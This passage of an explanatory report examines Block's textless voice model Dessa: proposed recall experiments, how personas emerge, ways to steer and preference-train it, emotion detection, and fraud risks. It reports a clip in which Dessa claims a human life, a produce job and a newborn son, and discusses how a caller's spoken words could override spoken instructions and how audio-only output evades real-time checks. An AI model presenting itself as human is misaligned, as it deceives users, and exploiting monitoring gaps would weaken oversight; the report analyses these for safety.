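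At 12.5 frames per second, the recordings contain 45 billion frames, while the transcripts contain about 12 billion text tokens. If the models take one step per frame or token, a single pass through the audio takes nearly four times as much computing. The team should therefore compare the models after the same number of passes, to measure how much each learns from the same conversations, and again after the same amount of computing, to measure how efficiently each uses it.

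The questions should come from the recordings. The team could search the transcripts for facts that speakers mention about 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times, and write 1,000 questions in everyday wording for each frequency. It should also add questions about facts that nobody mentions, to measure how often the models guess correctly.

All the models would get the same spoken questions. The transcript model can't process audio, so a speech recogniser would have to transcribe the questions for it. The team should also give it the exact wording, in case the recogniser's errors make it miss some answers.

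Base models may not answer when asked, so the main test should offer four possible answers and check which one the model finds most probable. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* introduced four-choice versions of the three standard tests for its own comparisons. Common names have an advantage in such a test, because a model gives them a high probability after almost any question. The team can correct for this by scoring each answer as

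score = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | neutral opening)

where the neutral opening is a phrase such as "the answer is". The score is high only if the question makes the answer more likely. With four choices, a score of 40 percent means that the model reliably knows about (40 − 25)/75 = 20 percent of the answers.

A second test should have the models answer freely, because people will use them that way. *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?* (2025) describes a suitable method. A recogniser transcribes the spoken reply, and a text language model decides first whether the reply contains an answer and then whether that answer is correct. This separates wrong answers from replies that don't answer the question, such as laughter or a change of subject.

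The main result would be a curve for each model showing how accuracy rises as speakers mention a fact more often. If the transcript model were right about half the facts that speakers mention 100 times, and the audio model reached that accuracy only for facts mentioned 1,000 times, the audio model would be a tenth as efficient at that level. Repeating the experiment with 10,000 and 100,000 hours of speech would show whether the gap grows or shrinks with more data.

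The gap will probably be widest for rare facts, because a model that has heard a name only a few times has had little chance to link its different pronunciations. But the audio model could do better on some questions. If people tend to sound hesitant when they say that Sydney is the capital of Australia and confident when they say Canberra, the recordings contain a clue that a plain transcript lacks.

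Block has the recordings and the hardware for this experiment. The researchers with early access can ask Dessa the questions, but to interpret its mistakes they would also need to know how often each fact came up in its training data.

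## Personas and steering in a model without text

In one of the clips Thurairatnam posted on X, someone asks Dessa how it is doing. Dessa answers, "man, I'm doing good, breh", and adds that it is tired. Caffier reports that Dessa says it is tired from a job picking produce, then says it and its wife are calling their newborn son Darius Johnson. Caffier writes that this voice, which differs from the one in the guessing game, has "the unmistakable cadence of an African American man".

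### Why Dessa talks like a person with a job

A model trained on conversation learns what people tend to say next. People who are asked how they are doing may mention work, sleep or their children. If Dessa learned only from people, as Block says, nearly every answer to that question in its training recordings came from someone with a body and a past, so "I'm an AI" would be an improbable reply. The model can also invent personal details, such as a baby's name. A name is likely to follow "we're calling him", and training rewards a likely name whether or not the baby exists.

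The recordings also contain many different speakers, so the model learns many ways of talking. Its choice of reply works roughly like this:

p(reply | history) = ∑ p(k | history) × p(reply | k, history), summed over kinds of speaker k

Suppose two kinds of speaker are equally likely before Dessa starts to talk. It picks its first sounds partly at random, and happens to pick sounds that the first kind of speaker is 20 times more likely to make than the second. The probability of the first kind rises from 0.5 to 20/21, or about 0.95. Dessa will then tend to keep that voice and say what such a speaker would say, but in the next conversation it may settle on the second kind. This would explain why the voice varies between clips, and why Block can say that Dessa picks "its own voice and personality".

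The model learns to associate voices with life stories in the same way. If speakers with a certain accent often mention manual work in the recordings, the model learns that connection, even if the pattern only reflects whom Block recorded. A sampling temperature below 1 can then exaggerate it. Suppose that, for one kind of voice, the model gives a manual job a probability of 0.6 and an office job 0.4, and that a single unit decides between them. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares the probabilities and rescales them, so the manual job's probability rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 69 percent.

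Block has not disclosed whether it tuned Dessa after the main training. The clip suggests that any such tuning did not teach the model to present itself as an assistant, because Dessa claims to be human in it, and developers normally train assistants not to do that.

### Reactions to the clip

Caffier does not quote the replies on X, and writes only that readers "can likely guess" what they were like. The News International's *Jack Dorsey’s Block launches Dessa AI voice model, but users aren’t happy* (2026) describes the response to the launch as mixed, despite its headline. Neither article reports how many people objected.

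The most likely objection is that a company advertised its product by pairing a Black man's way of speaking with a tiring manual job. A few weeks later, people raised a similar complaint about another product, an avatar that imitates the looks, expressions and mannerisms of a Black woman, according to *Critics Call Nuance Labs’ AI Avatar 'Emma' Digital Blackface* (Hill, 2026). "Digital blackface" usually means that people who are not Black use Black people's images or speech for their own purposes online.

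Block could reasonably answer that nobody wrote the produce worker's lines, and that a model of American conversation that never sounded Black would leave out millions of speakers. But a listener hears the same stereotype whether or not anyone intended it, and Thurairatnam chose to post the clip. One clip can't show whether Dessa stereotypes people in general. To find out, researchers could start several hundred conversations with the same question, note the voice and the job in each, and compare the results with the training recordings.

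Laidlaw (2026), in *Twitter founder's new talking bot nails human speech*, finds the voice impressive but calls Dessa "kind of dumb" once it has to decide what to say. This weakness is predictable in a model that learned to make likely remarks and, as far as Block has disclosed, has no task to perform.

### What developers lose without text

NVIDIA's PersonaPlex takes a written description of its role. A developer might write, "You answer calls for a pharmacy. Tell callers that you are an AI. Never recommend a dose." Changing the role takes a minute. Dessa has no text input, so a developer would have to speak the instructions. Dessa may have had little practice following such instructions, because people seldom begin a call by reciting rules that the other person then follows for an hour.

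Spoken instructions also lack a separate channel. A text-based system can mark the developer's instructions as separate from the user's words, but a full-duplex model usually has a single track for incoming speech. A caller who said "forget the pharmacy thing" would be using the same track as the developer, so the model would need some other way to tell the two apart.

Developers also teach assistants with written examples of good replies. Moshi learned its role from more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation scripted by a text model. Recording 20,000 hours of conversation between two people paid $25 an hour each would cost $1 million, not including studios and checking. A company like Block could afford that, but the speakers would have to improvise the part of a well-behaved AI, because if they read from a script, the model would still be learning from text.

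Checking the model's behaviour is also harder because Dessa's output is only sound. Moshi produces the words it is speaking as text, so a developer can search them for false claims or bad advice. Researchers can also inspect the reasoning that many text models write out before they answer.

A speech recogniser can transcribe Dessa's speech for checks without affecting the claim that the model was trained without text. This works well for reviewing calls afterwards but less well for stopping a bad reply. At 150 words a minute, a check that needs one second of speech lets two or three words through, and delaying every reply by a second would spoil the timing that makes Dessa convincing. The transcript would also miss sarcasm.

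### Steering with sound

A developer could play Dessa a recording before each call, such as 30 seconds of a patient person answering questions. Since the model continues whatever came before, it might keep that person's voice and manner. AudioLM could continue in an unfamiliar person's voice after hearing a few seconds of it, and dGSLM tended to preserve the style of a call's opening.

It is unclear how much a spoken prompt can control beyond style. Block wants researchers to study in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the conversation. The prompt may also lose influence as a conversation gets longer. At 12.5 frames per second, a 30-second prompt takes up 375 frames and half an hour of talk adds 22,500, so the prompt is then less than 2 percent of the history.

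Dessa might also be steered with labels. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Block推出全双工AI语音模型Dessa* (2026), notes that the speech systems ElevenLabs v4 and Fish Audio Drama 3 rely on tags to control emotion, and that it is unclear whether Dessa relies on something similar. These tags would not have to be words. A developer could number the speakers and moods in the training recordings, then set the numbers when the model runs. Block's statement that nobody steers Dessa describes the recorded conversations, so the model could still have a control that nobody used in them.

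A more lasting method is to continue training on selected recordings. One percent of the low estimate for Dessa's data would be 14,000 hours, seven times as much as the Fisher telephone calls. Block could select patient, well-informed speakers, or a single voice. The persona would still be human, because even helpline staff speak as people with human lives. The model would be likely to answer "I'm an AI" only if the recordings included someone saying it. The easiest way to find suitable passages is to search transcripts, so Block would be using text to select the recordings even if the model never received any.

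### Training on preferences

Selected recordings give a model something to imitate. Preference training instead compares the model's own replies and makes the better ones more probable. Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Align-SLM*, applied this to textless models. The speech model continued the same spoken opening in several ways. A recogniser transcribed the continuations, and a text language model scored how much sense each one made. The researchers then trained the speech model on pairs of better and worse continuations with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

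−log σ(β [log(p(w)/p₀(w)) − log(p(l)/p₀(l))])

Here w is the better continuation, l is the worse one, p is the probability under the model being trained, and p₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison with the original counts. Before training, p and p₀ are equal, so σ gives 0.5 and the penalty is −log 0.5, or 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the better continuation and halving that of the worse one lowers the penalty to −log 0.8, or 0.22.

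Lin and colleagues combined preference training with curriculum learning, which trains a model in stages of increasing difficulty. Their best scores were 77.9 percent on words, 86.8 on the easier story test and 61.1 on the harder one, between 3 and 10 points above the largest TWIST model, which had no such training. The models differ in other ways, so this is only a rough measure of the gain. Listeners also rated the trained model's speech as more meaningful. GSLM2 later scored higher on all three tests with better units and far more speech, so preference training is one of several ways to make a textless model more coherent.

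The feedback relies on text twice, in the transcript and in the language model that reads it. It conveys little information, at most one bit per comparison, so a hundred thousand comparisons would convey at most 12.5 kilobytes, about as much as 2,000 typed words. But a text model would still have judged what counts as sensible, so a developer who used this method could no longer call the training text-free. The transcript also doesn't record tone, so the model can't reward a reply for sounding kind.

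People could judge the recordings instead. *Align-SLM* rejects this as costly and slow, but a modest number of comparisons is affordable. Listening to two 20-second clips takes 40 seconds, so 10,000 comparisons would take about 111 hours. Listeners could mark down replies in which Dessa claims to live a human life. But they could favor only replies that Dessa sometimes gives, so if it never says that it is an AI, Block would first have to teach it that answer from recordings.

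### Rewarding good timing

Work from 2026 uses rewards to improve when a model speaks. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning*, start from a full-duplex assistant that already follows instructions. They pick short windows from recorded human conversations, around the moments when someone takes a turn, offers a backchannel or interrupts. The model produces several versions of each window, and a formula scores them. For the start of a turn, the score is

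exp(−τ²/(2s²))

where τ is how much earlier or later the model began than the person in the recording, and s sets the tolerance. If s were 0.3 seconds, starting 0.3 seconds late would score 0.61 and starting 0.6 seconds late would score 0.14. Other parts of the reward cover well-placed backchannels and penalise the model for talking on after an interruption.

Training then adjusts each version's reward relative to the others from the same window by subtracting the average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four versions earned 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0, their adjusted scores would be about 1.4, 0.5, −0.8 and −1.1. Training would make the first two more probable and the others less. A further penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour.

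Li and colleagues report better turn-taking, backchannels and handling of interruptions, with reasoning and instruction-following largely intact. Restricting the rewards matters because an earlier project, ASPIRin, found that rewarding timing through the model's full range of outputs could make its speech less sensible. ASPIRin addressed this by reducing the choice to speaking or staying silent.

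These rewards depend on when people speak, so a developer could adapt them to a textless model. Li and colleagues' recordings came with word timings, but software that detects speech could supply approximate ones. However, Dessa's timing appears to need the least improvement. Li and colleagues also warn that collections such as Fisher consist mostly of casual talk, which is a poor guide to being a helpful assistant. Their model already had abilities they could protect, but Dessa may have few of these if it learned only from conversation.

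### Whether hearing distress makes an assistant safer

Block argues that AI is gaining power and independence while remaining "nearly deaf to the emotion in our voices". It asks readers to imagine being in serious pain while a voice assistant carries on without detecting it. The concern is reasonable, because a transcript of someone saying "I'm fine" through clenched teeth leaves out the tone that suggests otherwise.

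To prevent harm when someone is in pain, a model that works from sound must also detect the pain and do something useful about it. Expressing emotion is a separate ability.

| Ability | Possible test | Public evidence for Dessa |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing emotion | Same words in a calm and a distressed voice | Reactions in selected recordings, where the words may have been enough |
| Expressing emotion | Listeners name the emotion in Dessa's voice | Several convincing recordings |
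| Responding well | Doctors or counsellors rate the replies | One life-advice recording |

For the hearing test, actors could record 200 sentences in both voices. Judges would then hear only Dessa's 400 replies and guess which voice each one responded to. Random guessing would be right half the time, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Dessa might not pass easily, since the models that Peng and Nuchged examined received emotional information but used it poorly. Dessa has no text model to favour words over tone, which may help.

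Responding well is harder to learn from ordinary conversation. When a man mentions chest pain, a friend may tell him it's probably heartburn. A model that imitates people will sometimes give the same answer in a warm, concerned voice, which could make the caller more likely to believe it. Here the words "my chest hurts" are enough to signal a possible emergency, so a text-based assistant with sound medical knowledge would be safer. Dessa's advantage is limited to cases where tone reveals something the words leave out. SmartArena's *Block ukázal hlasovú AI Dessa trénovanú bez textu* (2026) makes the general point in its headline that natural conversation is not yet proof of safety.

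### Deception and fraud

Croucher sees the danger in the voice itself. He writes that for decades callers could tell at once from a robotic voice that nobody was there, and that Dessa removes that signal. He accepts that a natural voice could help elderly people use health hotlines and could comfort the lonely, but the same warmth would lower an elderly caller's guard if a criminal were using the voice.

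His economic argument draws on a 2012 paper by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research. Herley argued that fraudsters benefit from absurd stories about Nigerian princes because answering replies takes time, and only the most gullible people respond to them. Software that can talk without tiring removes the need to filter people this way. One laptop handling a single call at a time could hold 144 ten-minute conversations a day.

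Croucher's examples of past deception are simpler. In 2025 an impostor imitated Marco Rubio's voice in messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, voters received automated calls imitating Joe Biden's voice, which a consultant said had cost $150. Both relied on copying a particular person's voice and did not require a model that could converse. Block has not shown that Dessa can copy a particular person's voice on request.

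Dessa has no written controls, which also makes it an awkward tool for fraud. A criminal who wants a caller to give the right bank's name and ask for a particular code would do better with a text-based system and a realistic voice. That protection would weaken if Block or anyone else found a reliable way to steer Dessa. If someone ran a copy on a private laptop, no company would be able to notice the calls, either.

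Dessa could mislead people even when no criminal is involved. In the produce clip, it answered a friendly question by claiming a human life, and a lonely caller could believe it. *This AI can speak like a real human* (Mark, 2026) reproduces a post by an X user who worries that people will grow attached to Dessa and withdraw from others. An operator could start each call with a recorded notice saying that the voice is artificial, but Dessa might still be describing a human life, including the baby, ten minutes later.

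Croucher points out that the FBI advises people to detect a cloned voice by listening to tone and word choice, the features that models like Dessa imitate best. He thinks the bureau's other suggestion, a secret word agreed within the family, will stay useful longer.

Block has invited outside safety researchers, but its page includes none of their findings. 凤凰网 reports that their testing focuses on deception, although Block's own invitation is broader. The researchers could start by asking Dessa whether it is a person, in many conversations and many voices.
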